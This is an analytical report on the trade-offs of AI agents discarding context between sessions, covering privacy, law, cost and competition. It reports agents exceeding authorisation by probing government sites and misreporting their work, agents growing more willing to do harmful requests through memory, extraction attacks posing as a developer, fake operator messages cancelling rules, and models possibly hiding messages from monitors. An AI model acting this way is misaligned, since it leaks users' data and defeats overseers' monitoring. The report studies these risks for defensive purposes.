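Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 US users who had wanted an AI to forget something. They sorted the information into 15 categories. Some, such as health and finances, are familiar from privacy law, but others, such as low self-esteem or tension with a colleague, are not. Whether users want something remembered also depends on context. For example, a user may be happy for the assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for a new job while still employed.

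People often had to share these things to get help, for instance with a legal problem or a relationship. Others said more than they meant to while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. Afterwards, some couldn't find the right setting, some deleted things repeatedly without knowing whether it had worked, and some did nothing because they thought nothing would help. The researchers recruited only people who had had this experience, so the survey can't show how common it is.

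Users have some reason to doubt that deletion works. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a user who removed a fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but later referred to it because the chat history still contained it. Deleting the original message may not be enough either, since in another example a reader could work out the user's location from the model's later replies alone.

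The table compares ephemeral context with a memory that users can edit and delete, taking the main objections one at a time.

| Objection | Ephemeral context | Deletable memory |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant brings up something private | Prevents it | Prevents it if the user finds and deletes every copy first |
| Another person who uses the account sees it | Doesn't help while the chat list remains | Doesn't help while the chat list remains |
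| A thief or an employee gets into the company's records | Helps only if the company also deletes transcripts | Helps only if deletion reaches transcripts |
| The company trains models on the chats | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| The company builds an advertising profile | Doesn't help if it uses transcripts | Doesn't help if it uses transcripts |

Ephemeral context is clearly better only in the first row. To market discarded context as a privacy feature, a developer would also have to delete transcripts. That conflicts with the safety purpose of the policy, because without transcripts the developer would lose much of its ability to investigate what a misbehaving agent did.

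### Whether people act on their concern

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents called chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. The study also found that $200 in value was not enough to persuade people to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their data. Unrestricted access would let an agent read everything a person has, which is a much bigger request than remembering past chats.

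People's behaviour suggests a weaker preference. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a finding by Malki and colleagues that users made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and often misunderstood what deleting data or opting out of training does. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of students, only two participants disabled memory during their second session, and both were unsure how that would work. Another participant expected the chatbot to perform worse without memory. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had enabled memory and never opened the page for managing it.

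The donated histories give a rough upper limit on how many of those users kept memory off. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 15 of the 80 participants (19%) had no memory entries, as did 291 of 1,057 (28%) in Zaman and Hoque's sample. These groups include anyone who always kept memory off, but also anyone who never typed anything that ChatGPT saved, so the true shares are probably lower. The figures also don't carry over to the general public, because people who give researchers their entire chat history are probably less worried about privacy than most.

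There are several possible reasons why concern and behaviour differ, and they have different consequences for a company that sells forgetting:

- Some users don't know that the assistant remembers or that they can stop it. They might switch to a product that forgets after a scandal or a leak, but until then they see no difference.
- Some don't trust the controls. They have as much reason to distrust a promise of ephemeral context, because a user can't check what happens on the company's servers. An outside auditor or a model that runs on the user's own device might persuade them.
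- Some dislike being remembered but value the convenience more, and forgetting would make the product worse for them.

Nobody has measured how large each group is. The main assistants already let users turn memory off, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offer temporary or incognito chats. A product that forgets everyone therefore attracts only the people whom these options don't satisfy. If 20% of users wanted no memory and three-quarters of them were content to turn it off, forgetting for everyone would appeal to 5% of users and take a feature away from the 80% who didn't object to memory. Many of the 80% might hardly notice, given how little memory changed people's ratings in the trials described earlier, but the 5% would still be a small market.

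Memory could also hurt a company if it made users more guarded. Several people in the Chinese interviews left out personal details or avoided whole topics, which can make the assistant's answers less useful. But the only experimental evidence, an exploratory finding by Akbulut and colleagues, is that disclosure grew faster with memory.

Xu and colleagues tested an option between keeping everything and forgetting everything. In their prototype, users choose in advance which of the 15 categories the assistant should never remember. When a conversation touches on one, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and by default deletes it after 24 hours. The assistant can still use the information until then, so users can get help with a private matter without first starting a special chat. Fifteen people did the same task with the prototype and with an ordinary memory page, and rated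 the prototype more usable and trustworthy. The test lasted about an hour and used invented scenarios, and all the participants had previously wanted an AI to forget something. Even they liked a rule that excluded certain topics and left the rest of the memory on.

### What summaries hide and what deletion misses

A developer that keeps memory can reduce the risk by storing less of each conversation. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured what is lost by storing less. They took 500 sets of past chats and added sentences containing random codes, such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". The system then stored each chat as the user's raw messages, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session.

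To measure usefulness, they asked questions that the assistant could answer only from the old chats. To measure risk, they played an attacker who can talk to the assistant but can't open its database. The attacker asked for the code outright, asked what the assistant remembered about the user, or posed as a developer who needed a dump of its memory.

| What the system stored | Gemma 3 12B: questions answered | Gemma 3 12B: codes extracted | GPT-4o-mini: questions answered | GPT-4o-mini: codes extracted |
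|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key personal facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts instead of raw messages cut extraction by about 60% and lowered the share of correct answers by about five points. Without this step, the same improvements help both the user and the attacker. When Gemma had raw messages and the software fetched six passages instead of one, correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, and extraction rose from 47% to about 90%. With summaries, fetching more passages no longer helped the attacker. Correct answers fell further on a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 12 points, though the researchers attribute part of that drop to a smaller set of questions.

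This test probably makes summaries look safer than they are, because a model writing down key personal facts is much more likely to include a diagnosis than a random code. Zaman and Hoque give an example of a ChatGPT memory, with identifying details changed, that records a user's treatment for opioid addiction. Summaries may therefore protect passwords and account numbers well but do much less to protect the secrets that people in the surveys worried about.

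Summaries also make deletion harder, because each one is another copy. In a smaller test with 50 sets of chats, the researchers deleted only the original message. Attackers still recovered the code from the key-fact summary about 20% of the time, as often as when nothing had been deleted. They never recovered it when the software deleted the summary, rewrote it from the cleaned text, or replaced the code with a redaction mark. The researchers looked only for exact matches, so the test can't show whether a paraphrased fact survives, and they didn't check caches.

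Deletable memory therefore requires a developer to track every summary made from every message. Ephemeral context avoids that work but reduces usefulness by much more than five points, since a model with no memory could answer almost none of the similar questions in Wang's test.

### What the law and business contracts require

Privacy law treats stored memory as an ordinary database more readily than it does a trained model. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a post by the law firm ZwillGen, that an application usually keeps its memories in storage the company can search, so the usual duties on access, correction, deletion, retention and security may apply. A developer whose agents learn by updating their weights would find it much harder to honour a deletion request, because it can't easily find or remove one person's data in the weights.

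Several duties bear on memory directly:

- Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their data and, with some exceptions, have it erased. The donors in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* got their histories by using the first of these rights.
- Companies must keep personal data accurate. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, after which the assistant wrongly concludes that the user's allergy has gone. California's privacy law, the CCPA, also gives a right to correction, and it counts inferences that a company uses to profile someone as personal information.
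- The GDPR tells companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than its purpose requires.
- The GDPR generally requires explicit consent, or another narrow legal ground, to process special-category data such as health information.

The last duty is the hardest to meet for an assistant that saves things without being asked. About half the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had such data in their memory, if its labels are roughly right. The paper also found that users had requested only 4% of all entries. GPT-4o's labels are not legal findings, and a company may have legal grounds that the entries don't show. But a developer could reduce the legal risk by asking before it saves health information, without having to discard everything else.

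These duties make memory more expensive. A company that discards context between sessions has no profile to correct, no inferences to disclose and no summaries to search when someone asks for erasure. It saves less if it still holds the transcripts, because most of the same duties apply to them.

Courts can also require a company to keep data that it had promised to delete. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider, with some exceptions, doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. A company can't preserve data it never stored, so orders like this are a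 reason to store nothing rather than store data and let users delete it. But the orders apply to company records, and an agent with ephemeral context could still leave a full set of logs that a court could order the company to keep.

Zero data retention is the contract term that most favors discarding context, because it limits what a provider can store for its business customers, but it doesn't limit what the customers store themselves. A bank can keep an agent's notes on its own servers and send them to the model at the start of each session. Anthropic's memory tool works this way, with the customer's own software storing the files. A law firm or consultancy that must keep one client's information away from another needs a separate memory for each client, which is a much weaker requirement than having no memory.

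Privacy law and these contracts therefore push developers towards memory that users agree to, can correct and can delete completely. None of the duties above requires developers to discard context between sessions. Doing so would save some compliance work, but a developer would still need another reason to accept the loss in usefulness. The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Electronic Privacy Information Center's draft law on memory in chatbots for teenagers, which has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

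## How to choose what to discard and how often

Privacy laws such as the GDPR can require a developer to delete personal data from stored context or memory, but they don't require a full reset after every session, and smaller changes can address most privacy complaints. A developer who discards context for safety therefore has to decide how much usefulness to give up, and can choose from several policies between keeping everything and keeping nothing.

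### Six policies, from strictest to loosest

The table compares each policy with an agent that keeps everything it learns as readable text. The ratings are rough because few experiments compare two of these policies directly.

| Policy | Likely capability cost | Likely safety gain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored memory | Total on tasks that need facts from earlier sessions, small on the rest | Largest, though files can still carry influence | Fair on cost, weak on the spread of goals |
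| Reset at each task, with a short inspected note | Small | Large if somebody really checks the notes | Fair on cost, none on inspection |
| Periodic deletion | Small if the harness keeps the main lessons, large if it deletes the wrong things | Depends on how quickly harm builds up between deletions | Weak |
| Size limit | Small to moderate | Moderate against gradual build-up, little against one bad entry | Fair, but only from stress tests |
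| Unlimited readable memory | None, though old entries cause mistakes | None, but reviewers can search the memory | Fair |
| Unreadable memory or changed weights | Possibly better than the baseline | Negative, because reviewers can't inspect what the agent has learned | Very weak |

How much worse an agent does without stored memory depends mainly on how many of its tasks need a fact that only an earlier session held. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built such tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay the right amount in a later one. The researchers checked automatically that the fact appeared nowhere else. Agents without memory failed all these tasks but completed 83–100% of the tasks that didn't depend on an earlier session.

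The complete failure follows from the design of the test, so the more useful figure is how often memory helped. On the simplest dependent tasks, agents with memory succeeded 55–100% of the time, depending on the type of memory and the kind of work. A developer can therefore estimate the loss from forgetting as

loss = share of tasks that depend on an earlier session × success rate on them with memory

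If one task in ten depends on an earlier session, and an agent would get 80% of those right with its saved context and none without it, discarding the context lowers the overall success rate by eight percentage points. If only one task in a hundred does, the drop is under one point. Reading a sample of past sessions should be enough to estimate the share of tasks that depend on earlier sessions.

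A short note can recover much of this loss, and it may work better than a large store. Mishra and Mishra also tested facts that changed between sessions, such as a customer's new address. Agents succeeded on 70–100% of these tasks when the harness rewrote a summary or a list of facts after every session, and on 35–70% when it searched a growing store of old text. The search returned old and new values together without marking which was current. Even when the results included the current value, agents used it only 55% of the time. Agents given every past transcript also handled changed facts well, but on simple support tasks this cost 2.7 times as much per session as using no memory. These figures come mostly from a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and from series of only four to six sessions.

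Inspecting the notes costs more than writing them. If a person paid $60 an hour takes 30 seconds to read a ten-line note, the reading costs 50 cents, while the note saved about three cents a session with Claude Opus 5.5. Reading one note in ten would cost an average of five cents a session. It would probably miss the first note that carried an unwanted goal, but a goal that spreads has to appear in many notes. Once the goal has appeared in ten notes, there is a 65% chance that a reviewer has read at least one of them, although the reviewer still has to recognise the goal.

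### What forgetting protects

An agent's behaviour can get worse as its memory grows, even if nobody attacks it or plants a bad goal. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested this on office assistants with eight designs of memory:

1. They created about 4,000 messages for a medical practice and 4,000 for a university registrar. They also used real mailboxes from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001.
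2. After every 200 messages, they froze a copy of the agent's memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests, without letting it save anything from them.
3. They ran each request again with no memory. They blamed memory for a violation only if the agent with memory broke a rule, the agent without it did not, and the offending content came from the memory.

Using the same requests each time was important because the emails in one Enron mailbox became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so violations also rose for an agent with no memory.

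Violations caused by memory usually became more common as the memory grew. On the two artificial message streams, designs that searched the whole history reached rates of about 30–50%, while a design that kept only the most recent messages stayed at about 10–20%, however long the history was. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but the designs ranked in the same order.

In a typical violation, the agent gave one person's details to another or repeated a fact that somebody had since corrected. Summaries caused another kind of error. In one example, the memory software read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and stored this as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. A developer who relies on summaries should therefore keep a separate one for each person or client.

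These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The 40 requests came from a set on which at least one memory design had already failed, and the AI judge that flagged violations was too strict. A person checked 855 pairs of replies and found that half of the judge's 161 memory-related flags were wrong. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise every rate by the same amount and so can't create a rising trend. I'm less sure, because the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe replies from agents with memory and only 5% of those from agents without it. Its error rate may also rise as the memory grows.

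In a second experiment, which did not use the judge, the researchers put unique strings in the credential files on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and counted a violation whenever one appeared in the agent's output, files or logs. In each of 20 tests, the agent's memory held a note of its own describing a workflow that could expose a credential. The researchers then added between 0 and 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. With nothing added, none of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a credential. With 5,000 tokens added, the combinations exposed one in 0–10% of tests, and with 20,000 tokens, in 10–35%.

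The risky note was the same throughout, so the difference came from the amount of text around it. This supports limiting the memory's size, perhaps to a low limit, since 20,000 tokens is a small memory for an agent that works for months. But each combination was tested only 20 times, so a 10% failure rate means two failures.

The two experiments support discarding context as a protection against ordinary carelessness with information, but neither measured whether an agent takes up goals of its own, which is Mallen's main worry.

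### Rules that disappear with the context

Discarding context can also remove the rules that keep an agent safe. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agents worked through a long series of ordinary requests, the harness compacted the context, and a user then asked for something that would break the rule. Chen tested each of seven models on nine such rules.

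No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After a single compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. For five of the models, Chen also checked whether the rule was still in the summary. These models never broke a rule that was still there, and broke 38% of those that were not. After four compactions in a row, the violation rate rose to 78%.

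After compaction, violations of rules that applied only to one company rose the most, by 50 points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, and models often refuse to break these norms even without a rule. A user's remark that nobody may touch the currency module is vulnerable in the same way as a company-specific rule.

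Whether agents broke the rules depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. Agents broke them in 7–13% of runs after a summary by GLM-5.1, and in 33–93% after one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lowering the summary limit from 300 words to 15 also reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%. The test used tight limits on purpose, so a harness that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules.

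The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. It caused no extra violations when the rule was in the standing instructions, which many harnesses leave intact, but it raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message and by 45 points when it came from stored memory. A reset reloads the standing instructions, so rules written there should survive it. Rules that exist only in the conversation or the memory store disappear, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that later sessions have no record of them unless someone supplies them again.

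A reset policy therefore has to reload its rules:

1. Keep the rules in a separate file that the agent can't edit and no deletion touches.
2. Load them word for word at the start of every session and again after every compaction.
3. Before discarding a context, search the user's messages for new rules and add them to the file once a person has approved them.
4. Test the new session with a request that breaks one of the rules.

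Chen tested a version of the reloading step in which the harness copied the rule back into the context after each compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. In a separate test, agents still completed 99% of the permitted requests. The method also worked when the harness reloaded 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one. Sixteen rules of that length come to about 750 tokens, which cost less than a cent over a 30-turn session. However, agents broke the rules in 17% of runs when a fake operator message cancelled them.

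Reloading rules into a short context may also make agents follow them more closely. Al-Tawaha and colleagues attribute the credential leaks partly to safety instructions losing influence as the memory around them grows.

### How often to delete

The right interval between deletions depends on how quickly the harm builds up. Suppose the violation rate rises steadily to a ceiling over 20 tasks and then stays there. Deleting the memory every 10 tasks would keep the average rate at a quarter of the ceiling, and deleting it every 20 tasks would keep it at half. Deleting it every 100 tasks would achieve little, because the average would be 90% of the ceiling. But if the rise takes 4,000 tasks, deleting the memory every 1,000 would keep the average at about an eighth of the ceiling.

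Both patterns appear in the research. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, the rates climbed gradually over thousands of messages. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated household that stored experience only from harmless tasks. Their rate of carrying out harmful requests rose sharply at the start and stayed high, and none of the models recovered its original level of safety. A developer can find out which pattern applies by using Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of running the same requests against frozen copies of the memory from different ages.

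*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a specific incident stored in an agent's memory can trigger bad behaviour, whereas retraining a model on its own experience makes it progressively less safe. In one test, a large coding model was given strategies distilled from its own past work, and its success rate on harmful coding requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. If an incident is equally likely at any time, deleting the memory every 100 tasks removes the incident's effects after 50 tasks on average.

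A size limit has a similar weakness, because a small store can still contain a harmful entry. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), memories of a user's biases led agents to choose worse settings for their tools, and a small share of biased memories had nearly as much effect as a memory full of them.

Deleting records need not reduce performance. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that runs a cleanup every ten tasks, or sooner if failures increase. It groups recent failures, turns each group into a short rule and deletes the original records. An agent using this system stored about 30% less than one that kept everything, and scored 7.6 to 11.9 points higher on three kinds of work. The coding result comes from a simulation, and the comparison doesn't include an agent with no memory, so it can't show what a full reset would lose.

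In one of Chauhan and colleagues' conversations, the questions were hard, so the agent failed often, and each burst of failures triggered another cleaning of its memory store. After 21 cleanings, the software had deleted 43% of the store, and the agent finished 19.5 points below the version that kept everything. The researchers had assumed that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. Deleting on a fixed schedule avoids this loop, as does keeping a backup that the agent can't read.

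The design also keeps the part that matters most for safety. It applies a rule to every context once the rule has held in five different ones, so a bad lesson could spread the same way as a good one, though rules fade if nothing reinforces them.

### Mallen's countermeasures

Forgetting is one of several ways to limit the spread of unwanted goals. In the post for Redwood Research, Mallen lists five:

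1. **Use the AI system itself.** The developer can ask it to help build test memories that contain bad ideas, to see whether they spread, and can ask it periodically whether the real memory shows signs of trouble.
2. **Repeat the safety audits during deployment.** This includes tests that tempt the agent to misbehave.
3. **Make the agent more stateless.** The developer can keep several independent memory stores, run some instances without memory, delete memory periodically or limit the context.
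4. **Monitor the agent with a stateless copy.** The copy checks the agent's actions but can't read its long-term memory, so a bad idea in the memory can't reach it.
5. **Keep the memory in readable text.** Mallen warns that this may be uncompetitive, and that models might hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

He expects that using the AI system, repeating audits and running a stateless monitor could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability, if developers do them well. He doesn't include making the agent more stateless among these measures. Five of the six policies in the table either make the agent more stateless or keep its memory readable, so on his view they should reduce capability more than those three measures would.

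He offers no measurements, and later evidence only partly supports him. Coding agents seem to lose little without memory of past tasks, and the strongest ones may lose nothing, but agents that need facts from earlier sessions fail completely without them.

A measure that barely reduces capability can still cost a lot of money. A monitor that reads the full transcript of each finished coding task would process 55K to 170K tokens per task, going by the transcripts in the REM experiments described earlier. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost $165 to $510 per 1,000 tasks before the monitor writes anything. A smaller model would be cheaper but might miss more problems. Audits mainly take staff time, and Mallen notes that the audit team may already be busy with the next model. Asking the AI system for help could fail once a bad idea has spread far enough that the system agrees with it.

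The stateless monitor is still attractive because only the monitor discards its context, so users keep an agent that remembers them. Its main weakness is that some harmful actions look innocent without the background. Independent memory stores also preserve most of the usefulness of memory. If a developer divides its agents evenly among 50 separate stores, an unwanted goal in one store reaches 2% of the agents, provided agents with different stores don't share files.

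### What forgetting costs over 1,000 coding tasks

A rough estimate in dollars is possible for REM, the system that gives coding agents short documents about past runs. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and assume $3 per million weighted tokens. As in earlier examples, they also assume that a person's time costs $60 an hour and that each task the agent fails takes a person half an hour.

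| | No memory | With REM | Loss from forgetting, per 1,000 tasks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tokens per task | 452K | 374K | 78 million tokens | $234 |
| Time per task | 11.9 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 52 agent-hours | Little, if nobody waits |
| Tasks resolved | 24.9% | 27.6% | 27 tasks | $810 |

The unresolved tasks cost more than three times as much as the tokens, and they remain the larger cost as long as each failure takes more than about nine minutes of a person's time. Agent time matters only if people wait for it. If a developer sat through every run, the 52 hours would be worth about $3,100 and exceed both other costs.

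The token saving is the most reliable of the three. Chen and colleagues ran the comparison three times, and the saving for 1,000 tasks would have been $222, $165 and $308. Writing a document after each task would reduce that saving by about $25. The time saving varied more, at 113, 10 and 35 hours, so most of the average comes from one run.

Unresolved tasks account for most of the total cost, but their number is the least certain figure. Its 95% interval runs from about 10 more tasks solved without memory to 64 fewer, so forgetting could save $300 or cost $1,900.

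Whether forgetting loses or gains solved tasks also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved fewer tasks with REM than without it in its single run. If that difference were real, forgetting would let it solve 71 more tasks per 1,000, worth about $2,100.

Taken at face value, the Sonnet figures imply that forgetting costs about a dollar per task, which a developer can compare with the damage that memory might cause. If a leaked credential costs $5,000 to fix, forgetting saves money when it prevents more than one such leak in about 4,800 tasks. The stress tests described above don't show how often forgetting would prevent a leak in ordinary use, because the researchers chose situations in which a leak was likely. A developer would have to estimate that from its own records.

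## Whether competition will let developers keep discarding context

A developer might work out that forgetting costs it about a dollar per coding task, decide that the safety benefit is worth that much, and still be unable to keep the policy up, because its customers can move to a rival whose agents remember. The argument that this will happen goes like this:

1. Memory makes agents noticeably better at what people use them for.
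2. Buyers notice, and they either pay more for an agent that remembers or stop using one that forgets.
3. At least one rival with a model of similar quality offers memory.
4. No law or agreement stops that rival.
5. Developers that discard context therefore lose customers until they give up the practice.

The conclusion depends on all four preceding claims. The experiments described earlier show that whether memory makes agents better depends on the work. Without memory, agents fail completely at tasks that need a fact from an earlier session, but the strongest coding models gain little or nothing from notes on past tasks. The other claims are about how buyers, companies and governments behave, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence on each.

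### Rivals that already remember

OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and its competitors followed in 2025. Gaertner records that Google promised Gemini users "no more starting over from scratch" in February 2025, and that by the end of April Meta was marketing its AI app as "built to get to know you". Claude's paying customers got memory in October 2025 and its free users in March 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, found memory in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity. Claude's was on by default on every personal plan.

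Competing companies already offer memory in their consumer assistants. They were still adding to it in November 2026, when Google launched a page where Gemini users can read, edit and delete what the assistant has stored (WAM, *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary*, 2026). No major company appears to have withdrawn memory for safety reasons.

Kumari, in *AI memory explained*, calls memory a "competitive differentiator". In her account, the first assistants competed on reasoning and access to information, and the next ones will compete on how well they understand the user. If she is right, discarding context would put a developer at a greater disadvantage as models become more alike, because a company whose model is no better than its rivals' has less to offer in place of memory.

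Apple is the closest to a counterexample. In May 2026, before the launch of its new Siri app, MacRumors' *iOS 27* (2026) relayed a report that Apple would limit what its assistant could retain and for how long, and would market this as an advantage. Users would choose to keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever. This is some way from ephemeral context, since an assistant set to "forever" would build up a long record. Kumari also describes how Apple's assistant can search a person's messages, emails and photos. It can learn about the user from these files, so it has less need of its own memories.

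Apple's design is still interesting for a developer that wants to discard context, because it stores the person's information on the phone. Apple says that when a request needs a larger model on its servers, the servers use the data only for that request and don't store it. However, Apple also sells the phone, and few other developers can rely on an assistant that comes with the customer's device.

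### Whether memory wins customers

The randomised trials described earlier found no sign that people rated an assistant with memory more highly, yet companies keep spending money on memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* calls it "a critical part" of ChatGPT. The company says it had to cut the computing needed for its latest memory system about fivefold before it could offer free users a good enough version.

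A company seldom spends that much on people who pay nothing unless it expects something back. No company seems to have published a randomised test of whether memory increases return visits, but OpenAI could run one. If it has run one, its decision to extend memory to everyone suggests that the result favoured memory. This is better evidence than a slogan, but it is indirect, and any gain might come from users who find it harder to leave rather than from happier users.

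Claude's growth in early 2026 suggests, however, that people will sometimes choose an assistant without memory for other reasons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that Anthropic made memory free to keep new consumers who had created "unprecedented demand" over the previous few days. Any of them on the free plan had chosen an assistant without memory, although ChatGPT's free plan had it. One possible reason is that Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertising just as ChatGPT began to show it. Anthropic evidently doubted that these users would stay if Claude continued to lack memory.

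Companies can charge for memory only for a while. Anthropic restricted it to subscribers for about five months, OpenAI gave its latest memory system to paying customers first, and Google's new summary page is officially for subscribers in the United States. Once rivals include a feature in their free plans, a company can't charge much for it, so a developer without memory mainly loses users rather than subscription income.

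Even a small effect on how many users return would add up. Suppose 95% of users come back each month when an assistant keeps their context and 94% when it doesn't. After a year, 54% of the original users remain in the first case and 48% in the second, which is 12% fewer. The published trials couldn't have detected a monthly difference of one percentage point, so a developer could conclude from them that discarding context does no harm and not know why it had lost the additional users.

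Google may already have the data to check this, because it offers less memory in Europe. OKdiario's *Qué sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, citing Google's help pages, reports that the feature for remembering facts about the user works only in the United States for now. (Vonk, writing on a Dutch blog two months earlier, mentions no such limit, so availability may vary by account.) The comparison would be rough because European and American users differ in many other ways, but a large gap in how many users return would probably show.

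### Memory as a reason to stay

A switching cost is the time or trouble it takes a customer to leave one product for another. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* notes that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their memory and chat history. In *Make the switch*, a Google announcement, Sanglaji (2026) says that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Switching gets harder the more someone uses a chatbot, whether or not memory improves its answers, so a company can profit from memory even if users are no more satisfied.

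In March 2026 both Anthropic and Google launched tools that make it easier to switch assistants by importing what the old one has stored. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's is only a prompt. The user pastes it into the old assistant, which lists everything it has stored about them, and then pastes the list into Claude. Google launched a similar tool 24 days later, though it may have been working on it already. Google's tool also accepts a file of the user's entire chat history. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the tool isn't available for work or school accounts, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

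These tools make it easy to move between assistants that remember, which seems to favour the companies that offer such assistants. A developer that discards context could also accept the list, since it is ordinary text, and use it as a standing instruction that the user owns. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters of these instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, according to Vonk. Five thousand characters is roughly 1,250 tokens, which would cost about a quarter of a cent per conversation at Claude Sonnet 5.5's price. The import prompt would also spare the user most of the work of writing a profile.

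A developer that did this would have to keep its users each month through the quality of its answers, since they could take the same text to a competitor the next day. A company with one of the best models could manage that, but it would be hard for one that is catching up.

The import tools also affect safety. If one company's assistant has written an unwanted goal into a user's memory, the prompt covers that entry along with the rest, and the user carries it into another company's product. Users can read the list before importing it, but most probably won't read it closely. Until 2026, there was no easy way to move memories from one company's store to another's.

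### Coding agents and business customers

Developers of coding agents probably face less competitive pressure to keep context. A file of instructions in the repository can hold most of what a strong agent needs from earlier sessions, and any company's agent can read it because the file belongs to the customer. A developer that discards only the notes its agents write for themselves therefore gives rivals little advantage.

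Business customers give developers reasons both to discard context and to keep it. Some sign contracts that forbid the provider to store their data. India TV's *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* reports that Google's memory summary requires a personal account. But businesses notice errors that consumers might overlook, such as a sales figure calculated under the wrong definition of a sale. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* summarises a report in The Information that OpenAI is building a data platform called Athena because at least one customer found its data analysis agent not accurate enough. According to the summary, the customer sets shared definitions, agents write down rules, and other agents reuse them.

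If the report is right, Athena supports the claim that buyers notice what an agent doesn't know. It also creates the channel Mallen worries about, where one agent writes and many others read. A person could approve each rule before other agents see it, which would keep most of the accuracy. The summary doesn't mention whether OpenAI plans to do this.

### Safety measures that companies dropped or kept

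In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes restraint depend on how far behind rivals are. The same competitive argument would apply to a developer that discards context and has no lead.

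Two of OpenAI's decisions that autumn, by contrast, cost it money and gave competitors an opening. In late September it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, according to Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026). Several things made these decisions easier to bear than a permanent policy of discarding context would be.

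The delays were short. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, or 3% of a year, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier version. OpenAI also cut the price by 20%. Discarding context, by contrast, imposes a burden in every session for as long as the policy lasts.

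Customers also kept what they already had. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. OpenAI cut its most advanced training off from the live internet, and its agents now practise on a large store of saved web pages, but ChatGPT users can still browse the web. A developer that switched off memory, however, would take away something users had built up over months.

Rivals were under the same pressure. Anthropic ended live internet access in its internal tests before OpenAI's announcement, and the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in the same week that OpenAI shelved its model, but initially released it only to selected cybersecurity workers. Shelving the model therefore hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than it would have in a normal autumn.

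OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling the user what work it had done. Paying customers would have minded these faults too, so nobody had to weigh safety against usefulness very hard, whereas with memory the two conflict directly.

The agents had also done something outsiders could see. OpenAI had to warn federal agencies, and lawmakers were already pressing the industry. No one has yet traced a comparable incident to a bad goal spreading through a customer's memory store. One well-documented case would probably do more to persuade developers to keep discarding context than any published experiment.

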